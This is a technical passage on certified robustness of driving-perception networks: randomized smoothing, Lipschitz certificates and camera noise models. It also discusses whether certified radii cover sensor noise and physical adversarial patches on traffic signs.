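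*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why these methods have not reached high-resolution images. The methods' running time usually grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, and their bounds on large networks often become too loose to prove anything useful.

Smoothing can handle larger detectors because it only has to run them. A detector's output includes numbers, such as the position of a box's left edge, so smoothing can't simply count votes. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues adapted the method by taking the median of these numbers over the noisy copies of the image, which is called *median smoothing*.

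The guarantee follows from the same worst case as for classes, in which a perturbation of L2 norm r lowers a probability p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Applying this to the probability that the edge lies to the left of a given column shows that, after any perturbation of norm r, the median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original noisy positions.

With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.17, the limits are the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the detector places a pedestrian's left edge between columns 900 and 912 on the middle half of the noisy copies, the smoothed detector's edge stays between those columns for every perturbation up to that radius. At a radius of 0.5, the limits are the 2nd and 98th percentiles, so they cover nearly all the noisy copies, including some on which the detector may have placed the box badly.

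A larger radius therefore weakens the certificate's guarantee about the box. Noisy copies of an image can also produce different numbers of boxes, so the method needs a rule for matching boxes before it can take a median.

### Street scenes, pixel by pixel

Segmentation has the most published results near full camera resolution. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) introduced a method called SegCertify and tested it on 100 Cityscapes frames. Each frame measures 2048 by 1024 pixels and has 6,291,456 values, slightly more than the running example.

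SegCertify sets a probability threshold τ in advance, so every pixel it labels has the same certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(τ). It uses 10 noisy copies of the frame to pick a candidate label for each pixel and 100 fresh copies to test it. The pixel gets that label only if the test shows that the label's probability under noise exceeds τ; otherwise, the model abstains.

Certifying a frame is difficult because each of its roughly 2.1 million pixels needs its own test. If each certificate had a 0.1% chance of being false, about 2,100 pixels per frame could have false certificates. SegCertify instead limits the chance of any false certificate in the frame to 0.1%. The simplest way to do this is to divide the 0.1% equally among the pixels, which allows each certificate about a one in two billion chance of being false.

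This makes the test much stricter than τ = 0.75 suggests, since a pixel needs the same label on at least 98 of the 100 copies. Fischer and colleagues use Holm's correction, which tests the pixels with the strongest evidence first and relaxes the requirement as more pass. It makes little difference here, because agreement on 97 copies is enough only after about 77% of the pixels have passed.

The next table lists L2 radii for SegCertify and two later methods, all of which give probabilistic certificates. "Half size" means the software shrinks each noisy frame to half its width and height before the network processes it, then enlarges the network's output. The certificate still applies to the full-size frame.

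| Method | Certified L2 radius | Even change per value, in grey levels | Pixels certified with the right label | Pixels abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, full size | 0.17 | 0.017 | 88% | 11% |
| SegCertify, full size | 0.34 | 0.035 | 34% | 40% |
| SegCertify, half size | 0.34 | 0.035 | 86% | 10% |
| SegCertify, half size | 0.82 | 0.083 | 82% | 16% |
| SegCertify, quarter size | 0.82 | 0.083 | 77% | 20% |
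| Diffusion denoiser (2023) | 0.17 | 0.017 | 77% | 24% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2023) | 0.34 | 0.035 | 65% | 36% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2023) | 0.67 | 0.068 | 47% | 53% |
| Hierarchical labels (2024) | 0.82 | 0.083 | 40%, with partial credit | 28% |

The SegCertify rows use HRNetV2, a segmentation network that Fischer and colleagues trained on images with noise of σ = 0.25 to prepare it for smoothing. Without certification, this network labels 91% of pixels correctly at full size, compared with 97% for the same network trained normally. Training with noise therefore lowers accuracy by about six percentage points, and certifying a radius of 0.17 lowers it by about three more.

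These figures give most weight to large areas such as road, buildings and sky. A pedestrian may cover less than 1% of a frame, so a model can get a high per-pixel score while missing most people. Mean intersection over union weights the classes more equally. For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area they cover together, then averages over classes and images.

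By this measure, the ordinary network scores 0.81 at full size, and the certified model scores 0.49 at half size with a radius of 0.82. This is a much larger loss than the drop from 97% to 82% of pixels. The score is still an average over 19 classes, so it doesn't show how well the certificates cover pedestrians.

### Three ways to a larger radius

Since the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(τ), adding more noise enlarges it. At full size, doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the radius from 0.17 to 0.34, but the share of pixels certified with the right label falls from 88% to 34%, because the network was trained at the lower noise level and labels the noisier frames poorly.

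Abstention accounts for only part of the loss. With 34% of pixels labeled correctly and 40% abstaining, roughly a quarter have a certificate for a wrong label. Laousy and colleagues later ran the same network with σ = 1.0 and found 6% correct and 31% abstaining, so well over half the pixels had certified wrong labels. Under heavy noise, a network can give the same wrong answer on almost every noisy copy, so the vote for that answer is nearly unanimous.

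Raising the threshold τ to 0.90 while keeping the noise at 0.25 also enlarges the radius, to 0.32, which is almost the same as with doubled noise. The network still certifies the right label for 86% of pixels at full size and abstains on 14%. The stricter test needs 300 noisy copies instead of 100, which increases the computing time per frame from 93 to 205 seconds on one graphics card.

The number of copies limits how high the threshold, and therefore the radius, can be set. With 300 copies and 2.1 million pixels to test, even a unanimous vote can't establish a probability above about 0.93. Fischer and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments on quarter-size images, where accuracy fell slowly as the threshold rose to 0.92 and then collapsed. They used 500 copies for a threshold of 0.95, which gives a radius of 0.41 at σ = 0.25 and 0.82 at σ = 0.5.

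The third way is to shrink the noisy frame. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.34, 34% of pixels are certified with the right label at full size, 64% at three-quarter size, 86% at half size and 82% at quarter size. If shrinking to half size averages blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, it cuts the noise from 0.5 to 0.25, the level the network was trained on. Shrinking further removes more noise but also more detail, so the share falls.

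Half size is therefore the best of these settings, even at the smallest radius, 0.17, where it matches full size in accuracy and reduces abstention from 11% to 6%. The best large radius in the paper, 0.82 with 82% of pixels correct, also comes from half-size frames, and a network run on full-size frames does not reach it. This radius is still only a twelfth of the one needed to cover a change of one grey level in every value of the frame.

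### Later smoothing methods

In the five years since the SegCertify results, researchers have tried to reduce both the damage from noise and the number of abstentions. Laousy and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of the segmentation network. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they can also estimate the clean frame behind a noisy one. The smoothing theorem still applies because the denoiser and the segmentation network together count as one black box.

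The method uses a denoiser with 552 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. Neither the denoiser nor the segmentation network needs special training for the certificate. At a radius of 0.34, the method certifies the correct label for 65% of pixels, compared with 34% for SegCertify at full size. At 0.67, it certifies 47%, compared with 6%. At 0.17, it certifies fewer pixels than SegCertify, 77% compared with 88%.

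Laousy and colleagues report an average gain of 21 percentage points across Cityscapes and a collection of everyday scenes. On street scenes, the gain depends on comparing their diffusion-based method with full-size SegCertify. SegCertify on half-size images had already reached 86% at radius 0.34 and 83% at 0.64, so shrinking the frame works much better than the diffusion model at a similar radius. Using more noisy copies with less noise also works much better, reaching 86% at 0.32.

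One advantage of the diffusion model over the full-size SegCertify runs with heavy noise is that it seldom certifies a wrong label. Its correct and abstaining pixels add up to nearly 100% at every radius. A car can at least treat an abstaining pixel as uncertain, but it gets no such warning when a wrong label is certified.

Anani and colleagues instead reduce abstentions by allowing less specific labels. A pixel whose label switches between "car" and "truck" under noise may still be stable as "vehicle", or as "dynamic obstacle" one level further up. Their method first runs the network on a few noisy copies of the image and measures how far the top class leads the next. It tries broader labels for pixels with smaller leads. It then tests the chosen label on fresh noisy copies, so the choice doesn't bias the test.

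The method never abstains on more pixels than SegCertify does with the same settings. But a model that called everything "object" would be easy to certify and of little use, so Anani and colleagues give broader labels only partial credit. A correct label that covers g of the 19 classes scores 1 − log g / log 19. For example, "human", which covers pedestrians and riders, scores about 0.76.

On 200 Cityscapes frames at a radius of 0.82, broader labels reduce abstention from 39% to 28% and raise the score from 0.36 to 0.40. The gains are smaller at 0.41, where abstention falls from 12% to 9% and the score rises from 0.86 to 0.87. At the larger radius, shrinking the frame helps more than broadening the labels, and SegCertify reached 82% at half size. A system could use both methods.

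Abstentions are also more common along the borders between objects, which matter because they show where a pedestrian ends and the road begins. On 100 Cityscapes frames, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of border pixels and 5.1% of other pixels. Broader labels reduced these figures to 13.7% and 3.7%, but they don't help at a border where the network's predictions are split between pedestrian and road.

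Abstention also depends on the scenes. On ACDC, a set of driving images taken in adverse conditions, SegCertify abstained on 21% of pixels at a radius of 0.17, three times as many as on Cityscapes.

### Certificates in less than a second

SegCertify takes 93 seconds per frame, so it needs about 46 minutes to certify one second of video at 30 frames a second. Some later methods are even slower. One, by Schuchardt and colleagues, gets stronger certificates by using the fact that each pixel's label depends mostly on nearby parts of the image. According to Massena and colleagues, it uses 153,600 noisy copies and takes 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image.

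Verification can be faster when the guarantee is weaker. The verifier NNV includes a method for segmentation networks that Hashemi and colleagues developed in 2025. It uses *conformal prediction*, which runs the network on sampled perturbations and computes limits on its output that hold, with a stated probability, for a new perturbation drawn in the same way. Ladner and colleagues note that this scales better to large networks and inputs. But the guarantee allows for rare perturbations that break the limits, and an attacker, who doesn't draw perturbations at random, may find them. A smoothing certificate covers every perturbation within its radius.

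Massena and colleagues keep a deterministic guarantee and still certify quickly by building the network so that its output can't change much faster than its input. A network is *L-Lipschitz* if the L2 norm of the change in its output is at most L times the L2 norm of the change in its input. In 2023, Laousy and colleagues wrote that networks with this constraint did not scale to datasets such as Cityscapes. By December 2025, Massena and colleagues had trained one on Cityscapes with pixel accuracy they describe as competitive.

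Suppose a pixel's highest label score exceeds the next highest by m. The smallest change in the scores that closes this gap lowers one by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, so its L2 norm is m/√2. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, no image perturbation with an L2 norm below m/(√2 · L) can change the pixel's label. With L = 1 and m = 0.3, the certified radius is 0.21.

The same limit applies to all the outputs together, so an attacker who uses part of the change on one pixel has less left for the others. A perturbation can flip several pixels only if the sum of their squared radii does not exceed the square of its norm. Adding up the squared radii, starting with the least stable pixel, until the total reaches that limit gives the largest number of pixels that any perturbation of that norm could flip. If the least stable pixels each have a radius of 0.01, for example, a perturbation of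 norm 0.17 can flip at most 289 of them, or 0.03% of a 1024 by 1024 image.

The certificate from Massena and colleagues gives a lower bound on accuracy for the image as a whole, while SegCertify's identifies a set of pixels that all keep their labels at once. Massena and colleagues can also compute the bound for a chosen group of pixels, such as those that show pedestrians. The bound is conservative, because some of the output changes it allows for may not correspond to any perturbation of the image.

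Certifying a 1024 by 1024 image, which has half the pixels of a full Cityscapes frame, takes less than 0.1 seconds. That is about 600 times faster than producing comparable certificates with smoothing on the same hardware. The certificate applies to the network itself, so the car doesn't have to run the network on noisy copies of each image and take a vote. The right labels are unknown on the road, but the same calculation can still give an upper bound on how many of the network's labels a perturbation could change.

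## Does a certified radius cover the noise of a real camera?

Ordinary camera noise falls outside the certified radius. It changes nearly every value in a frame slightly, and across the frame's six million values the changes add up to an L2 distance more than twenty times the largest radius certified on street scenes. But random noise seldom changes a network's answer, and one can show this by combining an L2 certificate with a model of the noise. The argument works when the noise in each value is independent of the noise in the others, so stripes, compression blocks and other patterned faults need separate tests.

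### Where the noise comes from

Each light-sensitive cell on a camera's sensor, called a photosite, turns some of the photons that reach it into electrons, which the sensor counts. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies from frame to frame even under constant light. This variation, called *photon shot noise*, follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a photosite collects 10,000 electrons on average, the standard deviation is 100, or 1% of the mean. If it collects 100 on average, the standard deviation is 10, or 10%, so dark scenes look grainier.

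The circuits that read out the count add *read noise*, and rounding to a whole number adds *quantisation noise*. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras, combines the three in a Poisson-Gaussian model:

σ_y² = K²(μ + σ_d²) + 1/12

Here σ_y is the noise in the stored value, μ is the mean number of electrons that light produces, σ_d is the dark noise in electrons, and K is the number of output steps per electron. The last term is the variance of a rounding error distributed uniformly over one output step.

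The standard treats read noise as Gaussian, but the read noise measured in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) has longer tails, so large errors are more common than they would be under a Gaussian. Heat also frees electrons in the sensor, which adds more noise in long exposures and at high temperatures. ON Semiconductor's *1/4-Inch Digital Image Sensor AR0140AT*, the data sheet for a sensor used in cars, gives an operating range of −40 to 105 °C.

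Photosites also differ in dark level and sensitivity. This *fixed-pattern noise* is the same in every frame, so averaging frames doesn't remove it. In extreme cases, a photosite is dead or stuck at full brightness. EMVA sets no threshold for calling a pixel defective, because the acceptable limit depends on the application.

### How strong it is in grey levels

Sensor makers quote a maximum signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where every 20 decibels is a factor of ten. If the brightest signal corresponds to grey level 255 on a linear scale, dividing 255 by this ratio gives the noise in bright areas. The table applies this to two automotive sensors and to two industrial sensors from Basler's *EMVA Data Overview*. The figures for the AR0231, whose resolution of 1928 by 1208 pixels is close to that of the running example, come from onsemi (formerly ON Semiconductor).

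| Sensor | Use | Maximum signal-to-noise ratio | Noise at full brightness, in grey levels | Noise at a quarter of full brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR0231 | Automotive | 42.8 dB | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| AR0140AT | Automotive | 41 dB | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| IMX174 | Industrial | 45 dB | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| EV76C570 | Industrial | 38 dB | 3.2 | 1.7 |

At night the camera collects fewer electrons and amplifies them, which amplifies the noise too. DXOMARK's *Automotive raw camera* (2024), a sample report from a company that tests cameras, describes a 3840 by 2160 pixel camera whose signal equals its noise at 2.29 electrons. By the Poisson-Gaussian model, this implies a read noise of about 1.7 electrons. Suppose the camera amplifies a dark area until it appears at grey level 50:

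| Electrons collected | Noise in electrons | Noise at grey level 50, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 18 |

A standard deviation of 2 grey levels is therefore a reasonable example for a daytime camera image, but too low for an unfiltered image taken at night.

### What processing does to the noise

These figures describe raw sensor data, but most networks read processed images. A colour sensor has a red, green or blue filter over each photosite, so it records one colour per pixel. *Demosaicing* software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. In the running example, the sensor measures 2,073,600 of the 6,220,800 values and software interpolates the rest, so neighbouring values share errors. EMVA's model for linear cameras assumes independent noise, so it excludes images that software has demosaiced, denoised or sharpened. DXOMARK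 tests for such processing by comparing the noise with a shifted copy of itself, and found that its sample camera's raw files were unprocessed.

The camera must also fit a wide range of brightness into 256 levels. In DXOMARK's example, the brightest usable signal is about 300,000 times the faintest. Image processors such as the one described in ON Semiconductor's *AP0202AT High-Dynamic Range (HDR) Image Signal Processor (ISP)* therefore apply a gamma curve, which brightens dark tones, and adjust contrast separately in different parts of the image.

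A typical gamma curve raises brightness to the power 1/2.2. This compresses bright areas, where shot noise is largest, and stretches dark areas, where shot noise is smallest. After the curve, shot noise on the AR0231 would be about 0.8 grey levels at full brightness and 1.0 at a hundredth of full brightness. Local contrast adjustment can raise the noise further in shadows.

Denoising can reduce the noise further. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark of aerial images, adds noise at five strengths, the weakest with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels. That is about 16.6 times the noise estimated for the original colour images, so the estimate for the originals is about 0.3 grey levels. It was made from finished images rather than by measuring the sensor.

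Compression comes last, and it differs between datasets. According to *Neural Network Generalization* (2019), the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes use lossless PNG files, whereas Berkeley Deep Drive has JPEG files from a variety of cameras and processing chains. Two datasets of similar streets can therefore contain quite different noise.

### Noise against the radius

Independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels in every value of the 1920 by 1080 frame has an L2 norm of 2 × 2,494 = 4,988 grey levels, or 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is about 24 times the largest radius that the smoothing experiments certified on street scenes, 0.82. As with the noise that smoothing adds, the norm hardly varies, so in practice every noisy frame falls far outside the certified ball.

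The noise also falls outside an L-infinity ball of radius 2 grey levels. About 32% of the values, or two million, change by more than that. The largest of 6.2 million draws from a normal distribution is typically a little over five standard deviations, or about 10 grey levels here.

Even much weaker noise exceeds the certified radius. At the 0.3 grey levels estimated for the aerial images, the noise has an L2 norm of 2.9. Rounding to whole grey levels alone produces an error with a standard deviation of 0.29 grey levels and an L2 norm of 2.8, more than three times the radius. Demosaicing by simple averaging reduces the L2 norm of 19.6 to about 15.

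The smoothing radius R is already the largest that the vote alone can support, so a better reading of the same certificate wouldn't help. Yan and Yin (2025) restate this result in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. For any perturbation longer than R, including any particular pattern of noise, some base network with the same vote shares changes its smoothed answer.

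### Why random noise rarely causes an error

That network has to be built around the particular noise pattern, but a camera draws its noise without regard to the network. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and lies at distance R from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, this part also has standard deviation s, no matter how many values the image has. The chance of an error is

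P = Φ(−R/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution.

With s = 2/255 = 0.0078 and R = 0.82, the boundary is 105 standard deviations away. The noise moves the frame by 19.6 in total, but typically by less than 0.01 towards the boundary, so the chance of an error is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Even at R = 0.17, the boundary is 22 standard deviations away and the chance of an error is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

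An attacker who points the whole perturbation at the boundary needs a length of only R. To have the same chance of causing an error, random noise must be longer by a factor that grows with √d, where d is the number of values in the image.

Whether an L-infinity certificate covers camera noise depends on how many input values the network uses. If the decision boundary is flat and depends equally on k values, each with independent noise of standard deviation s, then a certified radius of ε means the image is at least √k · ε/s standard deviations from the boundary. When ε and s are both 2 grey levels, that distance is at least one standard deviation if the network uses a single value and about 32 if it uses a thousand.

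Flatness is a strong assumption, because a boundary that looks flat close to the image may bend towards it farther out. For example, a network could answer correctly inside a sphere of radius 200 and wrongly outside it. A noise-free image 0.82 inside the surface is 199.18 from the centre. Noise of length 19.6 is almost exactly at right angles to the line from the centre to the image, so by Pythagoras' theorem the noisy image is √(199.18² + 19.6²) ≈ 200.14 from the centre. Nearly every noisy frame therefore falls outside the sphere and gets a wrong answer, even though the certificate for the noise-free image is valid.

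### An argument that doesn't need flatness

No camera records the noise-free image in that example. A certificate computed in a car applies to a recorded frame, which already contains noise, so a stronger argument is possible.

Suppose the camera takes two frames of an unchanged scene, with independent Gaussian noise in each. The model certifies a pixel in the first frame as "road" with L2 radius R. How likely is the model to label the same pixel differently in the second frame?

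1. Let D be the distance from a frame to the nearest frame in which the pixel isn't labelled "road". Moving a frame by some distance can't change D by more than that distance.
2. A standard theorem, *Gaussian concentration*, applies to any quantity with this property. Its chance of being more than t standard deviations of the noise above its median is at most Φ(−t), and the same limit applies below the median. The number of values in the image doesn't matter.
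3. In the first frame D is at least R, and in the second it would have to be zero. If the median of D is high, the second frame is very unlikely. If the median is low, the first frame was very unlikely.
4. The noise in the two frames is independent, so the two probabilities multiply. The product is largest when the median is R/2, which gives an upper limit of Φ(−R/2s)².

The table compares this limit with the flat-boundary estimate for a radius of 0.17.

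| Noise per value, in grey levels | L2 norm on the camera frame | Chance of an error with a flat boundary | Upper limit for any boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6 | Below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 5 | 49 | Below 10⁻¹⁷ | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 18 | 176 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

At a radius of 0.82, every entry in the last two columns would be below 10⁻¹⁶. For daytime noise, the 0.1% chance that smoothing produces a false certificate is therefore much larger than the risk from the noise itself. With noise of 18 grey levels, the noisiest night example above, a radius of 0.17 leaves a noticeable risk.

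The limit applies to the chance that a pixel gets a certificate on the first frame and a different label on the second. It is informative only where certificates are common, as in the experiments that certified the right label for more than 80% of pixels. The network must also be fixed before the camera records the frames, because a network trained on one frame could fit that frame's noise.

Unlike the noise in the model, real noise varies in strength with brightness, but the limit stays valid if s is the strength in the noisiest area. Poisson noise is close to Gaussian at high electron counts and less so at ten electrons. Demosaicing by simple averaging at most doubles the noise in any one direction, so it at most halves R/s. With a radius of 0.82 and 2 grey levels of noise, the limit remains negligible.

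An L-infinity certificate guarantees less. In the worst case, where the network's output depends on a single input value, an L-infinity radius of 2 grey levels guarantees an L2 radius of only 2 grey levels, or 0.0078 on a 0-to-1 scale. With noise of the same size, the upper limit is about 10%.

### From errors under noise to the nearest error

The link between noise and distance also works in the other direction. If a network makes errors on some share q of noisy copies of an image, with q below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within

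−s · Φ⁻¹(q)

of an error. This is the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*. Among all sets of errors with the same probability under Gaussian noise, the one with a flat boundary keeps typical copies farthest from any error. Every other shape brings errors closer.

With noise of 64 grey levels, or 0.25, an error rate of 1% means that half of the noisy copies are within 0.58 of an error. No verifier, however precise, could certify a larger radius for those copies. Certifying a radius of 0.82 on half of the copies would require an error rate of at most about 0.05% under this noise. Ordinary errors under heavy noise are therefore enough to explain small certified radii on noisy street scenes.

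The inequality gives no minimum distance to the nearest error. A network may make no errors on a million noisy copies of an image and still make one on an image very close to the original, in a direction that random noise almost never takes. Testing with noise can therefore show that a large radius is impossible, but it can't replace a certificate against an attacker.

### The noise that smoothing adds

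The noise that a smoothed model adds before voting is much stronger than the camera's. At σ = 0.25, the added noise has a standard deviation of 63.75 grey levels. Camera noise of 2 grey levels raises the total to √(63.75² + 2²) = 63.78, an increase of 0.05%. The vote shares, averaged over camera noise, are therefore almost the same as for a noise-free image.

The experiment is less useful for a car that runs only the bare network, because the noisy copies all carry about 64 grey levels of noise and none resembles a frame with 2. A network that works under the heavy noise will probably also work under the light noise, especially if it was trained on both, but the vote doesn't test whether it does.

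### Dead pixels, stripes and compression blocks

The probability arguments need noise that spreads over many independent directions, so they don't apply to a dead pixel, which is one large change in one place. On a surface at grey level 128, a dead red photosite lowers its own pixel's red value by 128. Demosaicing by simple averaging spreads part of the error to eight neighbours, for a total L2 norm of 0.75. This is within a radius of 0.82, so the worst-case certificate covers the fault without a noise model. Two such photosites, far enough apart that their errors don't overlap, have a combined norm of 1.06, which is outside that radius. An L-infinity radius of a few grey levels covers neither case.

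Noise that forms stripes is harder for a certified radius to cover. Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto (2020), in *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications*, note that the dominant noise in cars often comes from circuits around the sensor. They blocked the lens, fed electrical noise into the sensor's power supply one frequency at a time, and measured how much the rows of the dark image differed. This shows which frequencies disturb a given sensor model. Three runs on one sensor gave closely matching curves, even though the equipment was rebuilt before the last run. Cameras differ, and DXOMARK found no significant row or column noise in its sample.

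Suppose each row of the frame gets its own random offset, the same for all 5,760 values in the row, with a standard deviation of half a grey level, too faint to see in most scenes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, independent noise of this strength would have a standard deviation of 0.002 in every direction. The row offset has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √5,760 = 38 grey levels, or 0.15, in the direction that brightens one row evenly. A flat boundary at distance 0.17 in that direction is 1.1 standard deviations away, so the chance of an error is about 13%. At distance 0.82, the chance is about two in a hundred million.

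Interference at a single frequency is worse than random noise because it adds regular stripes down the whole frame. At an amplitude of half a grey level, the stripes have an L2 norm of 3.5, all of it in one pattern instead of spread over many. If a network is sensitive to that pattern, it is exposed to the full perturbation. This is a realistic concern for networks that detect lane markings, kerbs and other long edges.

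JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds each block's average brightness and finer patterns. At a common medium setting, the average moves in steps of 2 grey levels. A little sensor noise can push a block over a rounding threshold, and all 192 of its values then jump together. One such jump has an L2 norm of 0.11. The frame has 32,400 blocks, and jumps in three of them together exceed a radius of 0.17, while jumps in 58 exceed 0.82. Neither the certificate nor the Gaussian model can establish whether the jumps matter, because that depends on where the blocks are and how the network responds to their edges.

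### Testing and probabilistic verification

A network is *probabilistically robust* if at most a stated share of perturbations drawn from a stated distribution change its answer. For noise, this is closer to what a car needs than worst-case robustness. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) object in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* that ordinary verifiers treat all violations alike, so one counterexample, however rare, invalidates a whole region.

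PT-LiRPA replaces the guaranteed but loose neuron ranges of bound propagation with sampled ones. It runs the network on random samples from the perturbation set, records each neuron's lowest and highest values, and builds its bounds from them.

A classical result on *tolerance limits* determines the number of samples. It takes 4,603 samples to be 99% sure that at most one perturbation in a thousand falls below the lowest value seen. Marzari and colleagues add a limit on how far the true minimum may lie below the sampled one. On small images of digits and everyday objects, the method certified radii with at least 99% confidence that were up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers, 2.26 times as large as those from randomized smoothing, and 3.31 times as large as those from an earlier probabilistic verifier.

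Sampled ranges are much better suited to random noise than to attacks. For example, suppose a neuron adds up all the values in a camera frame, and each value can change by up to one grey level. Across 4,603 random samples, the sum would typically rise by no more than about 5,200, but an attacker who raises every value can increase it by 6.2 million. The perturbation set must also match the camera's noise. Random changes spread evenly between −2 and +2 grey levels have a standard deviation of 1.2, so matching noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels requires a range of about ±3.5.

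Direct testing needs no access to the network's weights and no formula for the noise. At 30 frames a second, a camera on a parked car can record 1,800 frames of an unchanging scene in a minute, with real noise that includes stripes and compression. If the network's prediction never changes, the chance of a change per frame is below about 0.17%, with 95% confidence, assuming errors in different frames are independent. Showing that the chance is below one in a million takes about 3 million frames, or 28 hours, for that one scene. Many shorter recordings of different scenes, temperatures and light levels are probably more useful than one long one.

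For rare conditions, testers can simulate the noise. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, tested a pedestrian detector on raw photographs that they darkened according to the Poisson-Gaussian model. In the real photographs, fewer than 100 of the 9,650 labelled instances of people, counted after cutting the photographs into slices, had an average below 100 electrons. With so few dark examples, the detector had appeared to work equally well at all light levels. On the simulated images, mean average precision, a score that combines missed people, false alarms and badly placed boxes, fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10, and the detector found nobody below 3.5 electrons.

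The camera's amplification stayed fixed in this test, so the fall reflects dimmer light in the scene as well as noise. In a second test, Pais and colleagues matched the amplification to real night photographs. Images darkened with the noise model gave scores closer to those from the real photographs than images that were only dimmed. At most overlap thresholds, the difference between the noise-model and real scores was within the margin of error, so simulated noise was a fair substitute for real noise for this detector.

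## Does a certified radius cover an adversarial patch?

A certified radius does not cover an adversarial patch, which changes a small fraction of the pixels by as much as the attacker likes. On the 1920 by 1080 example frame, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels typically changes the image by an L2 distance about a hundred times the largest L2 radius certified on street scenes. Researchers have developed separate certificates for patches, which limit the patch's size in pixels instead of the norm of the change.

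### How far a patch moves an image

The attacker prints a pattern and fixes it to a sign, a vehicle or the road. In the usual mathematical model, the altered image is

x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z

Here x is the original image, z is any image, and ⊙ multiplies value by value. The mask r is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, so the patch can show anything and the rest of the image stays the same.

A 100 by 100 patch covers 0.48% of the frame and contains 30,000 values. Its L-infinity norm can reach the full 255 grey levels. If each value changes by half the range, the L2 norm is 0.5 × √30,000, or about 87. The largest radius certified on street scenes is 0.82, which covers a patch of this size only if the patch changes each value by no more than about 1.2 grey levels. Changing all three values of a single pixel by half the range gives a norm of 0.87, which is already outside that radius.

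The attacker also chooses the position, and a 100 by 100 patch fits into the frame in about 1.8 million places. In each place, the attacker can change 30,000 values but not the other 6.2 million. A norm ball large enough to contain every image the attacker can produce this way also contains many that no such patch could produce.

### Enlarging the radius until a patch fits

L-infinity certificates become useless well before the radius reaches 255 grey levels. At a radius of 127.5, the perturbation set around every image includes the same uniform mid-grey picture. A network with certificates at this radius for a stop sign and a speed limit sign would have to classify that grey picture as both signs.

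An L2 radius of 87 is less extreme, but it still allows an attacker to erase most of what matters in a street scene. If a pedestrian 40 pixels tall and 16 wide differs from the background by 50 grey levels in every colour channel, replacing the pedestrian with background is a change with an L2 norm of 8.6. The squared norms of separate changes add up, so a radius of 87 allows an attacker to erase about a hundred such pedestrians at once. A network that still reported the erased pedestrians would be wrong, so nobody should want a certificate at this radius, even if a verifier could produce one.

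### Stickers on real signs

Researchers have used printed patches to make networks misread or miss stop signs, lose lane markings and mislabel parts of a scene. Most of these were research networks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published sticker attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four production cars. They designed each attack's stickers on two public detectors because they had no access to the cars' software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car.

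They drove each combination three times, at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. In 28 combinations, the sticker never hid the sign. In the other two, both with the same car, it hid a stop sign every time. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52% when a sticker designed on one network was tried on another. With only three runs per combination, a sticker that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

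Wang and colleagues think the success rate was low partly because the cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even when the testers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only when they drove past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach. If it has an independent 60% chance of working in each of five one-second stretches, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 0.6⁵, or 8%, of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once, so with the same odds it succeeds 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, of the time.

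The table shows how often each sticker hid a stop sign from the research detector it was designed for. The last column gives an estimated rate at which the sticker would hide the sign throughout an approach if the detector had such a memory.

| Attack | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 7% |
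| SIB | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 45% |
| FTE | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 48% | 5% |

No sticker works equally well at every distance. On detectors it wasn't designed for, the average success rate was 39%, or 13% with memory.

Memory can't fully explain the results on production cars. All six stickers failed against one car that showed no memory for stop signs, and the car that two stickers fooled did have such a memory.

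False signs have worked better on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), altered signs made cars display a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of runs. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, with signs directly ahead and off to the side. But the attack altered the sign's appearance, so it doesn't show what a small patch can do.

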